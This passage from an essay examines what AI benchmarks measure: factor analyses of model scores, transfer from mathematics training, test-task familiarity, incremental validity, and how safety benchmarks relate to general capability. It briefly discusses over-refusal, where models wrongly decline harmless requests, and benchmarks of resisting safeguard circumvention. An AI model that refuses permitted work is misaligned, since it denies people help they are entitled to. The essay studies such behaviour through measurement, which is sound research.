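| ChemLLMBench | Chemistry, such as naming molecules | Attention, *verbal comprehension*, *formal sciences*, relevant information, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied sciences, social sciences |
| Data Analysis | Data analysis | Everyday knowledge |
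| LSAT | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading | Everyday knowledge, social sciences |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | *Applied sciences* |
| Math | Mathematics | Atypicality, limits of one's knowledge, *logical reasoning* |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention |
| MenatQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Attention, *abstraction*, relevant information, *logical reasoning* |
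| Reasoning | Spatial and logical reasoning | Abstraction, relevant information |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving, analysis | Atypicality |
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | *Applied sciences*, *natural sciences* |
| TempReason | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |

Nine of the 14 benchmarks were not sensitive to any ability they are meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the 14 has good construct validity.

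That verdict is harsher than the evidence justifies, because the standard requires a benchmark's questions to cover a wide range of demands. A logic exam in which every question required logic at level 3 would fail the standard, although nobody could pass the exam without logic. Such an exam can't show how success declines as the logic gets harder, which is a real but smaller fault. ADeLe also has no scale for reasoning about time, so Zhou and colleagues treated a claim to measure it as a claim to measure quantitative and logical reasoning. The three benchmarks that failed on this count may measure an ability that ADeLe's scales don't cover. The finding about everyday knowledge is still useful, because a model that gets a TimeQA question wrong may just not know the facts.

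### How many abilities, and which ones?

If models have a stable set of abilities, studies that extract factors from scores should keep finding roughly the same ones. So far they have only partly done so. Burnell and colleagues and Maimon and colleagues both place summarising news articles under a comprehension factor. However, Burnell's team groups mathematics with reasoning, while Maimon's team groups it with judging the accuracy of summaries, under a precision and fidelity factor, and not with graduate-level reasoning. Kearns kept five factors, while Ilić and Gignac needed only a general factor and one narrower one. A stronger test would fix the factors from one study in advance and check whether they fit a new set of models.

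ADeLe's categories don't depend on such agreement, but many come from research on people and animals and may not suit machines. Ilić and Gignac had this problem with the human categories they tried first. Zhou and colleagues reply that they don't assume people and AI systems have the same structure of abilities. They chose categories that people can understand and left out some that make little sense for a language model, such as processing speed.

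The levels are a bigger worry than the categories, because they depend on how few people could answer a question, and a question few people can answer may be easy for a model. The success curves give a rough check on whether the levels reflect difficulty for models. Models' success drops sharply as the demand on attention rises, as it should if they do. It drops much more gradually as the demand for social-science knowledge rises, so those levels are a poor guide to which questions a model will get wrong.

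*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later paper that reuses the rubrics, explains that demand levels also describe what a fully competent solver needs. A model may reach the answer another way, such as by remembering it from training or eliminating the wrong options. Atypicality, volume and how hard the answer is to guess were enough by themselves for fairly good predictions. Part of ADeLe's success therefore comes from features of the questions that have little to do with reasoning or knowledge.

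About six of the 18 scales seem to be enough for prediction. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues tried using only guessability and five abilities: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. Average accuracy fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, and for o1 on new benchmarks, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.74. These results seem to contradict their claim that no smaller set comes close to the full list. All 18 scales may still be worth having to explain a particular failure, since someone who wants to know why a model got a medical question wrong needs a scale for medical knowledge.

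Even six useful scales wouldn't prove that models have six separate abilities. If every model had the same profile, only higher or lower, a question's demands would still help predict which questions each model gets wrong, but one number would be enough to describe how the models differ. In psychology, the linear logistic test model allows a question to have several demands but gives each test-taker a single ability. Comparing its predictions with those based on full profiles would show how much the extra abilities improve prediction.

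The shapes of the profiles are better evidence. Among the 15 models, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better mainly in logic, quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds, although the last result is based on only about 300 questions. These gains appeared even in a model with 7 billion parameters, which still scored much lower on knowledge than the largest models. When a small model is better than a large one at logic but worse at medicine, no single number can rank the two correctly for both.

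## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Even models with different strengths and weaknesses tend to improve at most tasks from one generation to the next. When Google released Gemini 3, for example, it published a table in which the model led on 19 varied benchmarks. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes two possible reasons for such broad gains.

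Under the *deep* hypothesis, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. Under the *contingent* hypothesis, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

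AI history has examples that resemble both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Correlations between benchmarks can't show whether the benchmarks measure a general capability. In the earlier one-factor example, coding and mathematics had loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and therefore correlated at 0.72. That calculation doesn't require the factor to be an ability. It could be the developer's budget, if richer developers buy more coding data and more mathematics data. With the same loadings, the scores would still correlate at 0.72, even if work on coding did nothing to improve mathematics.

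Forecasts depend on which hypothesis is right. If the contingent hypothesis is right, developers have to invest in every gain on every benchmark, and broad progress will last only as long as the investment does. If the deep hypothesis is right, models will also improve on tasks that developers never worked on. In August 2026 Epoch AI suggested one possible deeper cause, the length of text over which a model can keep reasoning coherently.

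### General capability and "Claudiness"

Burnham looked for evidence in the scores behind the ECI, which at the time combined 39 benchmarks. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and took each model's best result across reasoning settings. He then converted the scores to log-odds, estimated missing scores from the five nearest neighbours, and ran a principal component analysis.

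The first component captured about half the variance. This table shows the benchmarks that account for at least 80% of the total weight in each of the first two components, grouped by kind of task:

| Kind of task | Weights in the first component | Weights in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | GPQA Diamond 0.30, OTIS Mock AIME 0.28, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 0.25, FrontierMath Tier 4 0.19 | FrontierMath Tier 4 −0.26 |
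| Programming | Aider polyglot 0.29, WeirdML 0.26, SWE-bench Verified 0.23, GSO-Bench 0.22 | – |
| Agentic tasks | – | The Agent Company 0.42, OSUniverse 0.37, OSWorld 0.35, Factorio Learning Environment 0.33 |
| Video and visual physics | – | VideoMME −0.35, VPCT −0.28 |
| Other | LiveBench 0.27, SimpleBench 0.27, Balrog 0.27, CadEval 0.24 | – |

In Burnham's analysis, the first component's weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it seems to reflect general capability. The second has positive weights for agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so the component seems to reflect the developer more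 than the model's overall capability.

In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were consistent with noise. Burnham nevertheless took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent hypothesis. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. He thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, though skills could still carry over between fields despite that spending.

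A component like this is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the deep hypothesis, in which developers can only make a model better or worse overall. But it doesn't account for the much larger first component, which the two hypotheses explain differently.

### A general factor without a single cause

Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general ability. In his theory, the mind has a very large number of small independent elements, later called *bonds*. Each test uses a random sample of them, and tests correlate because their samples overlap.

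Suppose coding uses 8,100 of 10,000 bonds and mathematics uses 6,400. On average the two share 5,184. If each score is the sum of the bonds it uses, the correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by √(8,100 × 6,400), or 5,184/7,200 = 0.72. This is the same correlation as before, and a factor analyst would again find loadings of 0.9 and 0.8.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities start out unrelated but growth in one raises the other. For instance, a child with a large vocabulary reads more easily, and reading adds to the child's vocabulary. Suppose people have unrelated potentials for two abilities, with the same spread, and each ability ends up at its own potential plus half the level of the other. The two abilities then correlate at 0.8, although they had no common cause at the start.

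Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical general factor from a real capacity that causes it. Bonds and mutualism both produce a general factor without such a capacity.

Something similar could be true of AI models. Many benchmarks require a model to do arithmetic, keep track of a long text, find its own mistakes and give an answer in the right format. A developer who improves one of these skills will raise every score that depends on it. If this is why scores rise together, the truth is somewhere between the deep and contingent hypotheses, because work on coding helps with mathematics to the extent that the two share skills.

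### The factor depends on the models

Factor analysis can only detect abilities that vary among the models in the sample. If every model reads English equally well, reading English won't appear as a factor, even if every benchmark requires it. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. In early experiments with a long strategy board game, Epoch AI saw little evidence that models improve by playing it repeatedly. If no model can learn that way, no factor will reflect the ability, though one may appear once some models acquire it.

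The ADeLe Team (Zhou and colleagues) argues that this is one reason published studies find different numbers of factors, and that another is that some sets of benchmarks cover too few kinds of task. The team is promoting a rival method, but the statistical point is sound.

Krakauer studied how the general factor changed as new models appeared. Across 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Some of that came from newer models being better at everything, but the component still explained 77% after Krakauer removed each benchmark's linear trend over time. Mixing old and new models therefore exaggerates the general factor but doesn't create it.

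He also analysed two periods separately. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise, for example in code or new model designs.

That is possible, but seven models is a very small sample, and higher scores could also explain the weaker general factor. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left models less room to differ, and a narrower spread of ability weakens a general factor by itself.

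Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from subtracting the first component and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten correlations were negative and the average was −0.24, which he reads as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations, because the five benchmarks had almost equal weights. Each model's five remainders must therefore add up to roughly zero, so if one is above zero, the others must average below zero. With five equally variable remainders, the average correlation would be −0.25 even if no model had specialised.

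Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and short programming tasks at 0.53. These pairs could reflect two narrower abilities. Parallel analysis didn't support a second component, but it couldn't have done so here. The first component's eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a total of 5, which left at most 0.50 for a second component that needed 1.48 to pass. Krakauer accepts that the evidence for a second dimension is only suggestive until more data are available.

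### Noise and leftover correlations

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) had far more data. In *AI Cartography*, they analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks for over 4,000 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures and preferred a bifactor model, which has one general factor plus a narrow factor for each benchmark. Scores on the general factor rose strongly and consistently with model size, as Kearns would expect.

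Factor models normally assume *local independence*, which means that once we know an AI model's abilities, knowing whether it got one question right doesn't help us predict whether it got another right. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of questions that violated this assumption under all six structures. Such pairs might share an answer format, for example, or be open to the same shortcut. Hundreds of these questions carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

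Grouping questions by benchmark explained only part of these leftover correlations. When Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, the more flexible structures could still fit the data well. A good fit with a factor labelled "mathematics" is therefore weak evidence that the mathematics questions measure a distinct ability.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated where differences in benchmark scores came from. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for about 43% of the variance. The model's submitter accounted for about 9%, its architecture for 4%, and its type, such as a chat model or a merger of several models, for 2%. The submitter probably matters because people use different training data and tuning methods. Hardy and colleagues treat this variation as noise only when the goal is to compare architectures.

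When models were ranked by the general factor after adjusting for these influences, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%. The general factor is therefore much more reliable for identifying strong models than for identifying the best one.

Some training practices seemed to improve some abilities while weakening others. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format scored higher on the narrow factor for IFEval, a test of following instructions, and lower on the one for MuSR, which involves reasoning through long stories. The MuSR difference was much less consistent than the IFEval difference. The models also differed in other ways, so the chat training may not have caused either difference.

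### Training on one subject and testing on others

A developer can get around this problem by changing one model's training and measuring how its scores change. Suppose the developer trains the model on mathematics alone. If the deep hypothesis is right, scores in other subjects should also rise, in proportion to their loadings. With the loadings used earlier, a gain of 0.8 standard deviations in mathematics should come with gains of 0.9 in coding, 0.7 in science and 0.6 in law. If the contingent hypothesis is right, only mathematics should improve. If subjects share some skills, as in Thomson's theory, the gains should be largest in the subjects that share the most skills with mathematics.

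In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a text predictor that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They trained it on mathematics problems in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

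These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
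| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (detecting made-up claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores on all eight benchmarks outside mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning raised mathematics scores almost as much but lowered scores on six of those eight benchmarks. The strict contingent hypothesis can't explain the first result, and the strict deep hypothesis can't explain the second. Huan and colleagues found the same general pattern in more than 20 published models: gains in mathematics transferred better to other tasks in the models trained with reinforcement learning.

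The losses may reflect damage from supervised fine-tuning rather than separate abilities. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities the model gave to words much more than reinforcement learning did, including on tasks unrelated to mathematics, so it may have overwritten useful habits. HaluEval normally asks for a yes or a no, so random guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% probably means the model had stopped answering in the expected form.

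Some of the gains may also come from the form of the answers. Scores on ACPBench rose from 10.7% to over 65% under both kinds of training, perhaps because the original model often failed to give a usable answer. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other reasoning tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics, and report about 80% for reinforcement learning. Without ACPBench, the figure would be about 15%.

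The remaining gains are uneven. Science scores rose by 15 percentage points and programming scores by 11, while medical exam scores rose by less than 3 and instruction-following scores by less than 1. This pattern looks most like the result of a set of overlapping skills, although differences in the benchmarks' difficulty could also produce it.

### Practising for the test

Learning how to take a test can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the practice of training models on the kinds of question benchmarks use. They don't regard this as cheating, since the model never sees the test questions themselves.

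Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. In a second experiment, older models given this kind of extra training outperformed older models without it by about as much as the newer models had originally led.

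Another experiment shows that the newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, newer models had no clear advantage when the testers checked which answer a model was most likely to continue with, but they had a large one when the testers listed the options as in a multiple-choice exam. On MMLU, the advantage vanished when the testers stopped listing the options.

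A model that gets better at answering multiple-choice questions will improve on every benchmark in that format, whether the subject is law or chemistry. This makes scores on those benchmarks rise together, but the shared improvement is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a legal case.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect in models trained to reason. They compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 percentage points. To give all the models some practice, Wang and Heckel trained each one on a single question with a known answer, then on the test questions without showing it the answers. In this second stage, they rewarded the model whenever its answer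 matched the one it gave most often.

After this practice, the average gap almost disappeared. The main exception, a model trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of a test. The models scored nearly the same on both halves.

They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. But the practice they gave the original model was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the model was no longer untrained when they compared it with the others, and it may have learned to reason better too. Either way, a little practice produced most of the improvement, so a large jump in a base model's scores is weak evidence of a new general ability, including in Huan and colleagues' results.

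### What remains after equal practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that benchmarks correlated more strongly when all models received the same preparation. They fine-tuned a copy of each of 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. If benchmarks correlated mainly because some developers prepare their models for every test and others don't, giving all models the same preparation should have weakened the correlations.

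Two benchmarks ranked a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the practice and about 88% of the time afterwards. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. Among Qwen models alone, the share reached 93%. Differences in preparation had apparently made the general factor look weaker than it was.

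This is the best evidence here against the contingent hypothesis as an explanation of the first component. It also fits Burnham's second component, since a developer that works harder on some tasks than on others would create such a difference in preparation. But all the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the smallest had only 70 million. A range that wide makes a strong first component likely. Most of the tests were also multiple-choice, and none involved the long agentic tasks on which Claude models stood out.

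The general factor that remained rose with the amount of computation used in the models' original training, but it could still reflect several distinct abilities. More computation usually means a larger model, more text or both, and a model trained on more text can learn more law, chemistry and programming separately. Scores in all three subjects would then rise together because of the scale of the training.

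### Tasks that developers didn't prepare for

Developers can't easily prepare for a test if they don't know what it contains. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* tests models on an undisclosed game. A program plays random games to the middle and keeps the positions that have a single best move. The model gets a position as text and has to find that move. Epoch AI doesn't publish the prompts, the positions or the models' answers, so that nobody can identify the game.

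Models have improved at these puzzles, although Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that developers trained them on the game. Models also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which they rebuild large software packages from scratch. Early models didn't improve with practice at the board game, but Epoch AI reports that leading models have on average played it better than the median human since the release of GPT-6 Astra.

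These results are evidence against the idea that developers have to invest in each skill separately. They are weaker evidence for a single general ability, because the new tasks resemble familiar ones. The puzzles are much like chess puzzles, and someone who can program in Python already knows most of what programming in a rare language requires. Epoch AI considers it less clear how well skills carry over to tasks that differ more from the training data or whose results are hard to check.

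Burnham proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general component. If they rose along with it, that would favour the deep hypothesis, whereas if they stayed flat until developers began training for the task, that would favour the contingent one. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make weak generalisation look more common than it is.

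## What a specialised benchmark adds to a general score

With a general score, a tester can roughly predict how a new model will do on most benchmarks. A specialised benchmark costs extra to build and run, so it should provide information that the general score doesn't. People who believe in one general capability expect it to add very little, while those who believe in several abilities expect more. Someone who treats benchmarks as measures of specific tasks may want the specialised benchmark even if it adds little, because it samples the task directly.

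### Incremental validity

In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest recommended judging a new test by how much it improves on the predictions people could already make. Psychologists call this improvement *incremental validity*.

Suppose a company wants to predict how well different models will find flaws in its own software. It has a general index, which correlates at 0.70 with that outcome, and a security benchmark, which correlates at 0.80 with the index. If a and b are the correlations of the index and the benchmark with the outcome, and c is their correlation with each other, then together they explain

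R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

of the variance in the outcome. The index alone explains 49%. How much the benchmark adds depends on b:

| Benchmark's correlation with the outcome | Explained by the benchmark alone | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 31% | 49% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 54% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 65% |

In the first row, the benchmark looks useful by itself but adds nothing to the index. Because 0.56 is exactly 0.70 × 0.80, the benchmark is related to the outcome only through what it shares with the index. In the last row, the index adds almost nothing to the benchmark.

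The index and the benchmark correlate at 0.80 in every row, so that correlation alone can't show whether the benchmark is worth running. The index leaves 36% of the benchmark's variance unexplained, which could be luck or real skill at security. Telling the two apart requires data on the outcome, which AI researchers seldom have. Most of them instead check how well other benchmarks predict the specialised one, which is a weaker test.

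### An early version for safety benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on AI safety benchmarks. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. For a general score, they took the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, which captured 71% of the variance across 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

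Researchers often used MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-part conversations, and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment with human preferences. The general score correlated at 0.79 with MT-Bench and at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues concluded that the two alignment benchmarks largely measure capability, and recommended that the makers of new safety benchmarks report their benchmarks' correlation with the general score.

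The models tested ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and a range that wide raises correlations. A safety property can also be real even if it correlates highly with general capability. If more capable models cause fewer accidents, people are safer. But the correlation does undermine a developer's claim to have done something for safety beyond building a better model.

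### Zhu's test of economic benchmarks

Benchmarks that imitate paid work raise the same question, since buyers may think they measure something an intelligence score misses. Zhu studied four of them: GDPval, a banking test, a customer-service test and a test of command-line work. Zhu used data from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Of its 548 model configurations, 421 had enough scores to include. The main results come from the 96 that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

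Zhu fixed four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, before collecting the data:

| Hypothesis | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | Passed (74.5%) |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | Passed (0.505) |
| Adjusting for release date weakens it | Drop of at least 15 points | Failed (14.9) |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load mainly, at 0.40 or more | Failed |
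| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average does | Interval for the improvement excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Passed with linear methods |

The plan's file timestamp is 59 minutes earlier than the data's. Zhu deposited the plan publicly only afterwards, so the timestamps are weaker evidence than advance registration would have been.

To adjust for release date, Zhu fitted a straight line between each benchmark's scores and the models' release dates, subtracted the line's predictions and reran the factor analysis on what remained. The general factor's share of common variance would collapse if the factor were only a shared trend over time, and wouldn't change if it had nothing to do with time. The share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so we can't tell from these data whether release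 date contributes to the factor's dominance. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, which left 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points.

Even a large drop wouldn't mean the general factor is an illusion, because the subtraction also removes real improvement, as Kearns's adjustment for model size does. What remains is more relevant to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month.

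After the adjustment, parallel analysis again supported a single factor, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks all loaded on the same one, at 0.50 to 1.01. However, "economic" would be a doubtful name for that factor, because a general-knowledge test that penalises made-up answers loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks did.

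### Predicting a hidden benchmark

To test the last hypothesis, which concerned prediction, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and summarised the other 11 both as a plain average and as scores on three factors. For each summary, Zhu fitted a regression on four fifths of the models and used it to predict the remaining fifth's scores on the hidden benchmark. Zhu recalculated the factors each time without the models to be predicted, so that their scores could not affect the factors.

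The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations, and the 95% interval for the improvement in squared error was 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four benchmarks, but may not have improved for the customer-service test.

These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method. Another linear method gave almost the same result, but with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted all four benchmarks much worse than the average did. Zhu's plan didn't specify a method, and Zhu relies on ridge regression because it made the smallest errors with either summary. That is reasonable, but it means the results helped determine the choice of method.

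The reversal probably reflects the limits of decision trees more than any property of the AI models. A decision tree splits the data on one number at a time, so it is bad at adding three scores together, and 96 models are little data to learn from. Even so, the advantage is small enough to depend on the statistical method.

A regression on three factors could also beat a plain average even if there were only one ability. Some benchmarks would measure that ability better than others and should get more weight, as coding did in the earlier example with four benchmarks. Unlike a plain average, the regression can adjust the weights, so some of its gain may come from measuring a single ability better. A one-factor score with well-chosen weights would be harder to beat than a plain average.

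The three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks slightly more, on average, than predictions of the four economic ones. Zhu hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three remained among the predictors. The study therefore can't show whether economic benchmarks as a group contain information that academic ones lack. Testing that would require hiding all four at once.

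### How both results can be true

Parallel analysis found one factor, although three predicted better. These results are compatible because a second ability too small to pass parallel analysis can still reduce prediction errors.

In the earlier example, parallel analysis detects only one factor although the eight benchmarks measure two abilities. If we hide one benchmark, the average of the other seven explains 51% of its variance, while two averages, one for each ability, explain 56%. A modest second ability could easily have gone undetected in Zhu's data too.

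Zhu recommends that benchmark makers run both tests. They would first adjust all scores for release date and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. They would then hide the new benchmark's scores and check whether several factors predict them better than an average does. In Zhu's view, a benchmark that passes both tests measures a new construct. One that passes only the prediction test shares some finer structure with existing benchmarks, and one that passes neither measures general progress again.

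Failing both tests isn't enough to justify that last verdict. A benchmark whose scores are mostly noise would also fail both, and so might the first good benchmark of a completely new ability, because no other benchmark would measure that ability. Zhu acknowledges that such a benchmark needs an external criterion, meaning an outcome outside the benchmarks.

### Benchmarks that share a label

Makers usually justify a new benchmark by naming what it measures, such as reasoning or bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked how informative these names are. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety, and gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four where the answer format had distorted the scores.

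Capability benchmarks with different labels often correlated as strongly as those with the same label. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict hidden answers to individual questions in each pair of benchmarks, using either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Separate abilities raised the AUROC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so using separate abilities helped no more when the labels differed.

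By contrast, safety benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with others under the same label. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since a word like "bias" covers many things. But a model that does well on one bias benchmark may not do well on another.

The clearest difference that the labels captured was between refusal and over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and using separate abilities raised the AUROC by 0.062. Both scores might still depend on a single trait, how readily a model refuses. The shared-ability formula would miss this because it can't represent a trait that raises one score and lowers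 the other. Either way, a general capability score would not be enough to predict both results.

The format of a test also mattered, as Campbell and Fiske would have expected. A benchmark's gender-bias and race-bias versions correlated more strongly with each other than with tests of the same kind of bias from other benchmarks. In a further analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. Format had twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified format only by whether a language model marked the test, sharing a concept no longer helped predict the correlation.

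A new benchmark can seem to add information to a general score just because its format is different. If every test in the general score is multiple-choice and the new benchmark has free-text answers marked by a language model, it may look distinctive whatever its subject.

A benchmark's label can be misleading, as with BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about what the text implies. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result developers report for a new commercial model.

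Their analysis doesn't subtract general ability before comparing benchmarks. Two capability benchmarks could correlate strongly because both reflect general ability, and still differ in smaller ways, like the finer structure in Zhu's predictions. The result suggests that one capability benchmark can usually replace another when ranking a varied set of models. It is weaker evidence that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing.

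### Why better reasoning lowered a safety score

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is a method for finding out what individual benchmark questions measure. It uses a version of item response theory that allows for more than one ability. Ai2 applied it to the results of 100 open-weight models on over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method had no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, but it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

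These are some of the correlations between the dimensions and benchmark scores, with the sign of the safety dimension reversed so that a positive number means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.16 | 0.84 |
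| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ again groups with the reasoning benchmarks. HarmBench and StrongReject provide a lot of information that a reasoning score does not, so they are much better candidates for a separate safety score.

WMDP's strong negative correlation comes from how Ai2 scores it. The questions cover knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. Because the benchmark is part of a safety suite, a model gets credit for refusing or failing to give the dangerous answer. Models that reason better tend to know more of the answers, so they get lower safety scores. If Ai2 counted correct answers instead, the correlation would be 0.89.

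Ai2 found no significant link between WMDP and the safety dimension. A fall in a model's WMDP score may therefore mean only that the model is more capable, which could still make it more dangerous. The fall is not evidence that the developer has become careless about refusals.

General reasoning accounts for 79% of the variance in these models' WMDP scores, so WMDP adds fairly little as a measure of ability. It would be most useful for a model that breaks this pattern, such as one whose developer had removed dangerous knowledge without weakening its reasoning. That model's general score would stay the same, but its WMDP score would fall. The 79% figure comes from ordinary models, so it doesn't measure how useful WMDP would be in that case.

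The two dimensions also reflect Ai2's choice of ten safety tests and six reasoning tests. Ai2 points out that a different collection could produce different dimensions. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier. The method predicted hidden answers correctly 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on each model's average score on the benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for predicting how models would rank on random hidden questions.

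### Checking the scores against real work

All of these studies compare benchmarks with other benchmarks. Epoch AI has started collecting results that benchmarks can be checked against, by giving models work that its own staff do. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

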